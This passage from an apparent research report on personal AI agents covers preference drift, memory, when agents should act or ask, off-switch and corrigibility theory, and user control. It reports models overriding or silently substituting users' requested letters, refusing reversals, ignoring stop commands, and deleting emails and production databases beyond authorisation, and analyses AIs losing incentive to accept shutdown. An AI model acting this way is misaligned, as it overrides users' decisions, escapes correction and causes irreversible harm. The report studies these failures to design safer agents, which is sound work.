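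- Wants the cheapest fare. Evidence: 40 approved bookings. Scope: travelling alone. Status: active.
- Wants the shortest journey. Evidence: two recent changes to bookings. Scope: travelling with the child. Status: active.

Without the scope, an agent that had simply reset its estimate after the birth could now get the parent's solo work trips wrong.

When a request arrives, the writing model reads it together with the stored history and rewrites the records. It passes only the records relevant to the request to a second model, the agent, which then answers or acts.

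Lu and colleagues used 90 constructed questions to test whether the second model follows the labels. When a preference had been replaced, both tested agents answered correctly in 9 of 10 cases. When the user was alone but the preference applied only in the company of others, one agent was right in all 10 cases and the other in 2. So an agent can store a preference with the label "travelling with the child" and still apply it to a work trip.

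### Selective forgetting

An agent that forgets by age alone can lose facts that are still true and keep ones that aren't. A user who mentioned a nut allergy once, three years ago, still has the allergy, while last month's preference for a hotel near a building site may have ended with the job. If the agent multiplies its counts by 0.9 at each step, a single remark keeps less than 2% of its weight after 40 steps, whatever it was about.

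Selective forgetting removes or disables particular items and leaves the rest alone. HabitusMem's status labels distinguish superseded preferences, which newer ones have replaced, from retracted preferences, which may still be true but which the user has told the agent to stop using. Plain deletion would lose this distinction.

If an agent deletes a retracted preference but keeps the raw conversation history, it may infer the same preference again. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture and later wants ideas for a renovation. Three of the four possible answers bring the old preference back in different words. The agent rejects them because its memory still names the preference and records that the user withdrew it.

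That example went well, but the agents did badly on the constructed questions. The writing model marked the retraction correctly in all 10 cases, yet one agent answered only 1 correctly and the other only 2. A user who asks such a system to forget something has little assurance that it will stop acting on that information.

Summaries can also lose information that nobody meant to drop. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that compact text memories keep broad, stable preferences but can omit exact details, outdated evidence and negative evidence, such as what the user rejected. When a system repeatedly updates its summary, information from the middle of the history is especially likely to disappear. HabitusMem avoids this kind of loss by rewriting its records from the stored history each time, which takes more computation.

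Users also return to earlier preferences. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) builds this into a benchmark called Memora, in which simulated users strengthen, weaken and reverse earlier preferences. An agent that had erased the cheap-flight habit would have to relearn it from scratch if the user went back to cheap flights when the child was older.

### What the benchmarks simulate

Two larger benchmarks test whether agents keep up with changing preferences, and neither involves real users. For *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to generate conversations between a chatbot and 1,000 fictional people with more than 20,000 preferences in total. These people mostly reveal their preferences in passing, for example in an email they want polished. Some preferences change later, as when a user who liked vegetarian recipes takes up a fitness routine and asks for high-protein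 meals. Users ask the chatbot to forget others. The system being tested must then pick the one answer out of four that suits the user, so guessing scores 25%.

Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI models from 2025, which were right in 40.1% of cases when a user's preference had stayed the same and 35.4% when it had changed. The second figure varied by 10.5 points either way, so the gap is uncertain. Stereotypes made a clearer difference, with the models scoring 48.9% when a preference matched the stereotype for that kind of person and 33.0% when it went against it. This suggests that an agent helping a new parent may rely on assumptions about what parents want instead of the user's own history, which is a different error from sticking to old habits.

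*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on their actions rather than their answers. Agents use 66 software tools to order deliveries, book local services and arrange travel for 56 fictional users. Between some tasks, a user gains, drops or changes a preference. The agent isn't told and has to infer the change from new conversations and from logs of searches, orders and reviews, some of which are misleading. Another language model plays the user and scores the result.

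When it could read the whole history, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts and completed 33.7% of tasks on all four attempts. With a memory it maintained itself, its average fell to 45.4%. Newer models have since replaced it, so these figures will date quickly, but the pattern of errors may last longer. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items over items that fit the preferences in the user's history. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the true preferences, the Claude and DeepSeek models reached only 51.2% and 52.7%.

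Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on both benchmarks with two agents, one running on Qwen3.5 and the other on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their scores can't be compared with those above because they used a different simulated user and judge than Chen and colleagues did.

| Information given to the agent | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench 2.0, Qwen | VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
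| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Best other compact memory | 48.9% | 43.8% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 32.9% | 35.7% |
| Whole history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| True preferences | not tested | not tested | 33.3% | 38.4% |

HabitusMem beats the other compact memories in all four columns, but reading the whole history still works better in three of them. On PersonaMem-v2, HabitusMem's records are about 60 times shorter than the history they replace.

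These gains are weaker evidence about preference drift than they seem. When Lu and colleagues withheld the current request from the writing model, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell to about 40% and 34%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing what is relevant to the request. Leaving out the training examples that teach the model to revise old beliefs raised accuracy slightly with Qwen, to 54.4%, and lowered it slightly with DeepSeek, to 47.3%. Removing the labels for evidence, scope and status from training lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

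On PersonaMem-v2, the writing model read only the beginning of each history, typically about 7,000 of 32,000 tokens (pieces of words). When Lu and colleagues gave most of that space to the latest messages instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by about three points. This suggests that the score didn't depend mainly on changed preferences, which the latest messages should reflect best.

Both benchmarks also guarantee that a change leaves a trace somewhere in the record. The parent's record might contain none until the first override.

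### When history overrides the request

A user can make a change in goals clear by stating what they want now. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, proposes that a permissible present instruction should govern the task, even when it departs from the user's earlier profile. The history may give the agent a reason to check whether the change is intended, but the decision stays with the user.

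Yang tested whether six models follow such a rule. Each model first spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove Alex, a senior technical employee. The executive kept defending the removal in some runs, and wavered or came to regret it in others. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason and asked for an email offering Alex the job back or, after the regretful conversations, an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

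Without the preceding conversation, the five models Yang checked wrote the requested text in all 130 runs. With it, GPT-5.5 wrote the text in 45 of 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. When they didn't write it, Claude mostly asked for an explanation first, while Kimi mostly refused outright. Of the 197 texts written with the conversation included, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

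In a second scenario, a founder talked through a stock market listing, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses wrote the email as asked. In 45, the models withheld it, and in 36 they wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

Some of this resistance is reasonable. A good human assistant would want to know why an executive had reversed a position after ten rounds of discussion. Yang did not test what happens when the user explains. The models had also helped build the case that the request contradicted, which is a stronger commitment than a log of past bookings. The history was a single long conversation, so the result may not carry over to memory kept across months. Substituting an email that announces a different decision is harder to excuse, because the user may not notice the change.

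Yang's third study measured that risk with 360 people in July 2026. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it. When the lead investor pulled out most of his money, they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave scripted replies that differed between six groups.

| Assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing | Favoured suspension at the end |
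|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing the history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

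The substituted letter interfered most with users' decisions and made them least suspicious. People who received it rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them than did people who got the letter they had asked for. Of the 45 people who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. A system that recorded only task completion would have counted all 45 as successes.

The study also found that asking, in the form of a polite offer of advice, reduced the share of people who sent a letter from 88.3% to 60.7%, about as much as open resistance did. Part of that drop may have occurred because people in these groups had to repeat the instruction before they saw a draft. Yang concludes that an assistant should save such questions for decisions with high enough stakes.

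In the first row, 43.3% of people ended up favouring suspension even though the assistant simply obeyed. An instruction can therefore be an unreliable guide to what someone will want an hour later, particularly when the money is imaginary. Yang's rule still holds, because it is about who has the authority to decide, whether or not the latest instruction is wise.

The rule also allows for instructions meant to last. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant followed the earlier instruction, and he was delighted. The midnight shopper's request to hold orders until morning is similar, since she authorised the delay herself. If she insists at one in the morning that she is cancelling the arrangement, the programmer's case is less useful as a guide, because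 he never said he was cancelling his instruction.

Under this rule, if the parent asks for "a direct flight, please", the 40 cheap bookings should not matter. But a request can outrank history only on the points it mentions, and "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" mentions neither price nor journey time. The agent then has to recognise that it is missing information it needs. VitaBench 2.0 includes tasks of this kind, in which the right choice depends on a circumstance the agent can discover only by asking or looking it up. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on the ordinary personalised tasks, and Chen and colleagues found that agents often went ahead without the missing information.

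## When the agent should act, ask or give way

An agent that isn't sure whether its user wants the cheapest flight can book it anyway, ask first or do nothing. Deference means leaving the decision to the user by asking, waiting or stopping when told to. Designers have written rules for this choice since the early 1990s, and most of them compare the agent's confidence with a threshold.

### Two thresholds

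Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe agents that learned to sort a user's email and manage a calendar. When something new comes up, such as a meeting invitation, the agent looks for the most similar situations in its memory, for example the closest five. It picks the action that the user mostly took in them. It also computes a confidence level, which is high when the closest cases agree and the user did something else only in less similar ones. The agent then compares this level with two thresholds:

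- If confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action.
- If confidence is also above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acts without asking and lists the action in a report.

Users set both confidence thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. The agent stores an action as a new example only after the user has approved it, so it doesn't count silence as approval.

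Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and nearly all the wrong predictions had low confidence. The users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent.

Confidence of this kind measures how consistently the user made the same choice in similar situations. After 40 cheap bookings, the five most similar cases are all cheap bookings, so the agent is confident about making another. It can take account of a difference such as "travelling with a child" only if its description of a trip includes that feature, and Maes and Kozierok had to choose the features by hand.

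The thresholds also work badly when two habits conflict. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) gives the example of an email from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The user files nearly all of David's messages in one folder and all hockey pool messages in another. The agent's scores for the two folders are close, at 2.272 and 2.201, so its confidence is low. An agent with only two thresholds would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that it hadn't acted.

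Fleming and Cohen add a "bother" threshold for such cases. Whether the agent interrupts depends on how close the scores are, how important the actions are and how often it has interrupted recently. It leaves other questions in a box in the corner of the screen. Once the user answers, the agent proposes a narrow rule for hockey messages from David and a general rule for all hockey messages. The user decides how broadly the answer applies by accepting, editing or rejecting these rules.

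This helps when the record contains a conflict. The parent's record doesn't, because all 40 bookings point the same way.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derives the thresholds from what the user stands to gain or lose. His example is Lookout, a Microsoft program that analysed each email the user opened and could bring up the calendar or fill in an appointment. From the text of the email, it estimated p, the probability that the user wanted this help. The expected value of acting is then

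p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

where u is the value of each outcome to the user. Horvitz works out the value of doing nothing and of asking in the same way, and the best choice is whichever option has the highest value.

Suppose a right booking is worth 10 to the parent, a wrong one −10 and no booking 0. Answering a yes-or-no question takes time and attention worth 1. Let p be the probability that a booking would be right. If the parent always answers correctly, the agent books only the right flights, so asking is worth 10p − 1 on average. Booking without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

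| Chance that the booking is right | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 8.8 | 9.6 |

The agent should do nothing if p is below 0.1, ask if p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and act if p is above 0.9. These two values serve the same purpose as the tell-me and do-it thresholds.

Asking is better than acting when the loss it is expected to prevent, 10(1 − p), is greater than the loss it causes. In general, if a mistake causes a loss of L and a question causes a loss of c, the do-it threshold is 1 − c/L. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5 for the wrong milk (a loss of 2) and 0.99 for a non-refundable ticket (a loss of 100), so even an agent that is 98% sure about the ticket should ask. The value of a right booking doesn't affect the threshold, because the parent gets that value either way.

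An open question can be worth more than a request for approval. Suppose the agent asks what matters most on this trip, and the parent's answer always leads it to the right flight. If asking subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome, the question is worth 8 however bad the agent's first guess was. The request for approval is worth only 5 when p is 0.6, because a "no" leaves the parent without a flight.

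An agent can also do part of the job. When Lookout couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A booking agent could similarly hold a fare overnight, if the airline allows it.

How disruptive an interruption is depends on the situation. Horvitz found that users wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so Lookout waited longer to offer it. If a user didn't respond, Lookout apologised and withdrew the offer. Users could also specify how much they valued each outcome, or set the two thresholds directly.

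All these calculations depend on p. If the agent puts p at 0.98 because of 40 old approvals, it can follow the rule perfectly and still book the wrong flight.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it has one possible action and is unsure of U, the value of that action to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

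An agent that acts at once bypasses the user. A robot might do this by disabling its off switch, and a booking agent might do it by buying a non-refundable ticket before the user can react.

If the human always decides correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. A robot that doesn't wait can do no better than act when its average estimate is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

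E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected gain from deferring to the user is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad. If a right booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and the user rejects wrong ones, an agent that is 60% sure expects 6 from deferring and 2 from acting, a gain of 4. An agent that is 98% sure gains only 9.8 − 9.6 = 0.2. If asking reduces the value of a booking by 1, the more confident agent stops asking. If its true chance of being right is still 60%, it averages 2 per booking by acting, when asking would have averaged 5.

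People also make mistakes. Suppose the parent gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The agent that is 98% sure then expects 9.6 from acting and 9.3 from deferring, so it prefers to act even when asking carries no penalty. With these payoffs, asking without a penalty is worthwhile only if the agent is more likely to be wrong than the user. If the agent's true error rate is 40% instead of the 2% it assumes, deferring would earn 5.5 and acting only 2.

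Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Δ is the robot's incentive to defer. The variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the value of the action. The average estimate is μ, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is strong when the robot is unsure and the human judges actions well, but it can turn negative when the robot is sure and the human is erratic.

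An agent is sometimes right to withhold an off switch from its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child one. But an overconfident booking agent would use the same reasoning to withhold an off switch from an adult who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

Their model of human error also favors deference, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under its formula, someone who errs 5% of the time over a booking worth 10 would err less than 0.3% of the time over one worth 20. A tired parent booking expensive tickets may not be that careful.

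*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) covers a version of the problem in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. An agent has this defect if it stores "prefers the cheapest flight" with no measure of how sure it is.

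### When a refusal looks like a mistake

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits accepts the human's decision. An agent that followed only its own estimates might not. Suppose the parent refuses the cheap flight. The agent was 98% sure and assumes a 5% error rate, so it has two explanations to compare:

- The flight is right and the parent made a mistake: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.
- The flight is wrong and the parent answered correctly: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019.

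The agent would put the probability that the cheap flight is still right at 72%. Booking it against the parent's wishes would have an expected value of 4.4, compared with 0 for giving way. If the agent had started from 0.6, it would have put the probability at only 7%.

A second refusal would change the agent's mind if the two mistakes were independent. But the agent might assume that whatever caused the first mistake, such as tiredness, also caused the second.

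Some models in Yang's experiments gave the user's history more weight than the latest instruction, so an agent built on one of them might book a flight its user has just refused.

Researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI have argued about a general form of this problem. *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from the idea that an AI uncertain about its proper goal should accept a shutdown because people know something about that goal that it doesn't. But the AI may do even better by observing people until it has learned what they know, and then it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the research group of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

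An agent that stops deferring does little harm if it has learned correctly, but much more if it is certain and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which an error in the agent's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. More evidence doesn't help if the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. If an agent describes trips only by price and airline, it can't infer that the parent is travelling with a child, and it may attribute the refusals to carelessness.

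In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But this advantage depends on a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can do worse than one that simply obeys. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obeying.

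The human may also lack information that the agent has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that even when the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the AI to act without deferring. For example, the parent might refuse a flight with one change without knowing that a strike is likely to cancel the direct one. In their model, limited communication can even make the AI defer less. But a booking agent can usually mention the strike when it asks, so it has less reason to act alone.

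### Ways to keep the agent correctable

*Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defends building AI that is uncertain about what people want. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano concedes the narrower point that uncertainty alone doesn't keep an AI open to correction once it has taken in all the evidence, so its way of learning values must eventually lead to the right answer. Many researchers think this is very hard and would prefer an AI that accepts correction even if its learning has gone wrong, a property called corrigibility.

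The designer could make the agent always ask the parent by keeping its uncertainty wide, for instance by capping its estimate at 0.89. If the agent would have been right 98% of the time, each question loses 0.8. If the true figure is 0.6, each question gains 3. Always asking is therefore better only if more than about a fifth of such confident estimates are that far off, and it also makes people stop reading the questions.

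Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off. In their simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Added uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An agent that compares hundreds of travel itineraries would therefore lose more usefulness from added uncertainty than one that decides whether to reorder milk.

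The agent has a better reason for doubt if the user may have changed. Fully updated deference assumes fixed preferences, but an agent that expects preferences to change never finishes learning. With a 1% chance of change before each trip, the estimate after 40 approvals was 0.94 instead of 0.98. This difference is enough to reverse the result above. After a refusal, the agent puts the probability that the cheap flight is right at 45%, so it gives way. But if the agent assumed that the parent errs 10% of the time rather than 5%, the probability would be 64% and it would book the flight anyway.

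The override could instead be a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason either to resist a cancel button or to keep it working.

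*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats a stop as an outside interruption that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. It shows that some learning methods can still find the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, so the agent does not learn to avoid them. A personal agent should learn from a cancelled booking, though, because it is evidence about what the parent wants, and an agent that ignored it would propose the same flight next month.

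*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) proposes separate goals in a strict order of priority. Deference comes first and success at the task last, so no expected benefit from the task can justify ignoring an instruction to stop.

A booking agent is an easier case than the advanced AI in most of this debate. Its developer can put the cancel function in ordinary software that controls the payment, outside the language model. The agent can then use its estimate to decide whether to ask, while a fixed rule makes it accept a refusal. A parent who refuses by mistake misses a booking but can usually ask again.

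The rule needs care because stopping can sometimes do harm. If the parent presses cancel while the agent is changing a ticket, the agent may have given up the old seat but not yet booked the new one. The rule also doesn't help with bookings the parent doesn't know about and so can't refuse. For those, it matters whether the agent asks before booking.

### Training an agent to ask

Designers can also train an LLM agent to decide for itself when to ask. The PPP method, named after productivity, proactivity and personalisation, does this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Sun and colleagues add up three rewards for each attempt:

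- Productivity: a reward for completing the task.
- Proactivity: a bonus of 0.05 if all the agent's questions are easy to answer, minus 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take extra work, such as reading documentation.
- Personalisation: a bonus of 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference about how to interact, and a penalty for each violation.

The agent therefore loses nothing by asking easy questions, whereas each question in the flight example lost the parent a tenth of the value of a correct booking.

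Sun and colleagues used an LLM to make precise task descriptions vague. Another LLM, GPT-5-Nano, played the user and could consult the precise version when it answered. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences, such as no questions at all or answers in a particular data format. The researchers trained the agent on 12 of these preferences and tested it on all 20.

One set of tests involved finding the relevant functions in a program, and the other involved research questions. In the table, the question score is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. The preference score is the percentage that followed the user's preference, counting only sessions in which the agent asked something.

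| Agent | Code: task | Code: questions | Code: preferences | Research: task | Research: questions | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |
| Base model before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| No proactivity reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
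| No personalisation reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

With the task reward alone, preference scores fell in both research and code. Adding the other two rewards prevented this. The task score was then only half a point lower for code than with the task reward alone, and slightly higher for research.

In the code tests, the agent trained without the personalisation reward followed users' preferences even less often than the agent trained on the task alone. It had learned to ask good questions, but it probably also asked them of users who wanted none or wanted them only at the start.

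The fully trained agent also learned when a question was useful. With vague descriptions, it went from asking questions in 50% of coding sessions to 100%, and from 51% of research sessions to 85%. With precise descriptions, it still asked in few sessions. Without the proactivity reward, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't easily answer.

Real people were somewhat less satisfied than the simulated users. In the trial with programmers, participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions with the trained agent. But the agent asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the comparison models did, and some participants found its questions excessive or generic. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulation's inaccurate estimates of how much effort an answer takes.

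Sun and colleagues' agent learned to notice when a request leaves something out, but they did not test goals that change. After 40 cheap bookings, the user model supplies the missing details, so even a request as short as "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" looks precise.

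## What a user needs in order to control the agent

If the agent doesn't ask about the flight to Lisbon, the parent has to notice the wrong assumption and correct it. How well that works depends on the agent's controllability, the degree to which a user can see, redirect, stop, undo and retrain what the agent does. Controllability has six parts, and an agent can have any one of them without the rest. Each example below is a booking agent that offers only that one:

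- Knowing what the agent has learned: a settings page lists "prefers the cheapest fare". The parent can't change the entry, and the agent buys tickets without showing its steps.
- Seeing what the agent does and plans: a live log shows the agent moving towards a fare with two changes, and the parent can only watch.
- Redirecting it: the agent obeys an instruction such as "direct flights only", even halfway through a search. But the parent has no way to see when such an instruction is necessary, and the agent forgets it after the trip.
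- Stopping it: a button halts the agent at once. The parent can't see what it has already bought, or return it.
- Undoing its acts: every ticket is refundable for 24 hours. The agent still buys without warning, and next month it buys the same kind of ticket again.
- Making a correction last: a rule against overnight connections applies from the next trip onwards, but the parent is stuck with the ticket the agent has just bought.

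An override can redirect, stop or undo an agent's action, but its value depends on whether the user notices the mistake. In the earlier example, asking a question reduced the value of a booking by 1 and a wrong booking lost 10, so the agent should act alone only when it is more than 90% sure. Suppose the parent can now cancel a wrong ticket, which reduces the loss to 2. If the parent notices every mistake, the threshold falls to 50%. If the parent notices only one mistake in five, the average loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, and the threshold is 88%. A generous refund policy therefore justifies very little extra autonomy when the user misses most of the agent's mistakes.

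### Direct manipulation or delegation

Computer scientists argued about how much control users need long before LLMs. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT, who had designed the email agents with two thresholds, debated it at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once. Actions should be quick, small and reversible, and the display should respond within a tenth of a second. In his laboratory's FilmFinder, 1,500 films appeared as dots arranged by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to narrow them down. He argued that people who can see and predict what software does stay in control, and so are willing to take responsibility for the outcome.

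He also doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate what a person might spot. When his group plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a treatment decision, they saw strange lines, which turned out to be people brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. This doubt carries less weight now that LLM agents can search data for patterns that nobody specified, but the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable agents are.

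Maes replied that some tasks aren't worth doing yourself, however good the interface is. She wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. She was happy to give up control over the details as long as the mechanic did a reasonable job and saved her time. She thought computer users would also have to delegate, because the web was too large and changeable to display, most users had no training, and users had more and more to keep track of.

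A user can delegate in this way and still control the important decisions. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let people create agents to buy and sell second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, sell it within two months and lower the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated within those limits.

By the end of the debates, the two positions were close. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptation "below the table" as long as it did not interfere with the user's ability to predict what would happen. A car engine, for example, adjusts to the temperature, but the car still moves when the driver presses the pedal.

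To control an agent, users need to be able to predict what it will do, which is harder when it adapts to their habits. For example, a parent can predict that the agent will book the cheapest flight as long as its model of the parent's preferences stays the same. Once the agent updates that model, the same request produces a different ticket. Agents that adapt quickly to a change of goals are therefore also the most likely to surprise their users, unless they tell users what they have changed.

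Maes's case for delegation also had a limit, which she acknowledged. She chose tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. Her argument is therefore stronger for letting an agent reorder milk each week than for letting it buy a non-refundable ticket.

### Regret without an error

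Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) came fairly close in *Assistant or Actor?*. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, handle files and send messages. The documents were invented and the emails went to a test account. After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

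| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a concern, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user accepts that the agent did the task well but regrets that it acted without explicit approval.

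One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was context to add or leave out. This case is harder for the agent to get right than the earlier one of the personal payment card, which nobody had authorised, because here the agent did what the student asked. The student had delegated the task but expected to keep control of the last step.

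A milder version appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule file in their folder. The file did no harm, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it.

It isn't certain that nothing had gone wrong. The email task had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email's quality. Pochampally and colleagues inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a scale. Every student did the tasks in the same order. Students might have felt no regret with a version of OpenClaw that showed them drafts.

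The students were much less keen for the agent to ask first in the assignment check than before sending an email, even though handing in the wrong file would have been worse than sending a clumsy email. Pochampally and colleagues suggest this was because the email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. A simpler difference is that the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before doing anything with it. High stakes alone evidently don't make people want to be asked, but the study can't establish which other feature does.

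The study also can't show whether the feeling lasts, because each session took only about 45 minutes and the agent had no history with its user. After 40 good emails, the same students might be glad that the agent no longer shows them drafts.

Few people seem to want an agent to have all of the control or none of it. In a survey of 64 students before the sessions, 6% preferred full delegation and 5% preferred full manual control. Another 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system, and 33% wanted mostly manual control with occasional help. After the sessions, 15 of the 20 students asked for a better preview, the most requested protection.

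### Overrides that fail

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, collects public reports of many kinds of failure between people and AI systems, from invented sources to agents that ignored a command to stop. In one case, a Meta employee who directs work on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail messages in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to terminate the program, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

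She could see what the agent was doing, but she could stop it only from outside the interface she used to direct it. Other cases ended the same way. When a German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning, he was away and couldn't turn it off from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

A stop command typed into a chat is weak because the model has to interpret it like any other text. Limits set in advance have the same weakness. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to freeze all changes. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against other requests. A cancel function outside the language model, like the one suggested for the booking agent, avoids this weakness.

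A stop button works only if the user has time to press it. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS when it found an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed much more, and in about nine seconds the agent used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. No user could have read the log, understood it and pressed a button in that time. A delay before deletions take effect would have helped, as holding a fare overnight would help the parent.

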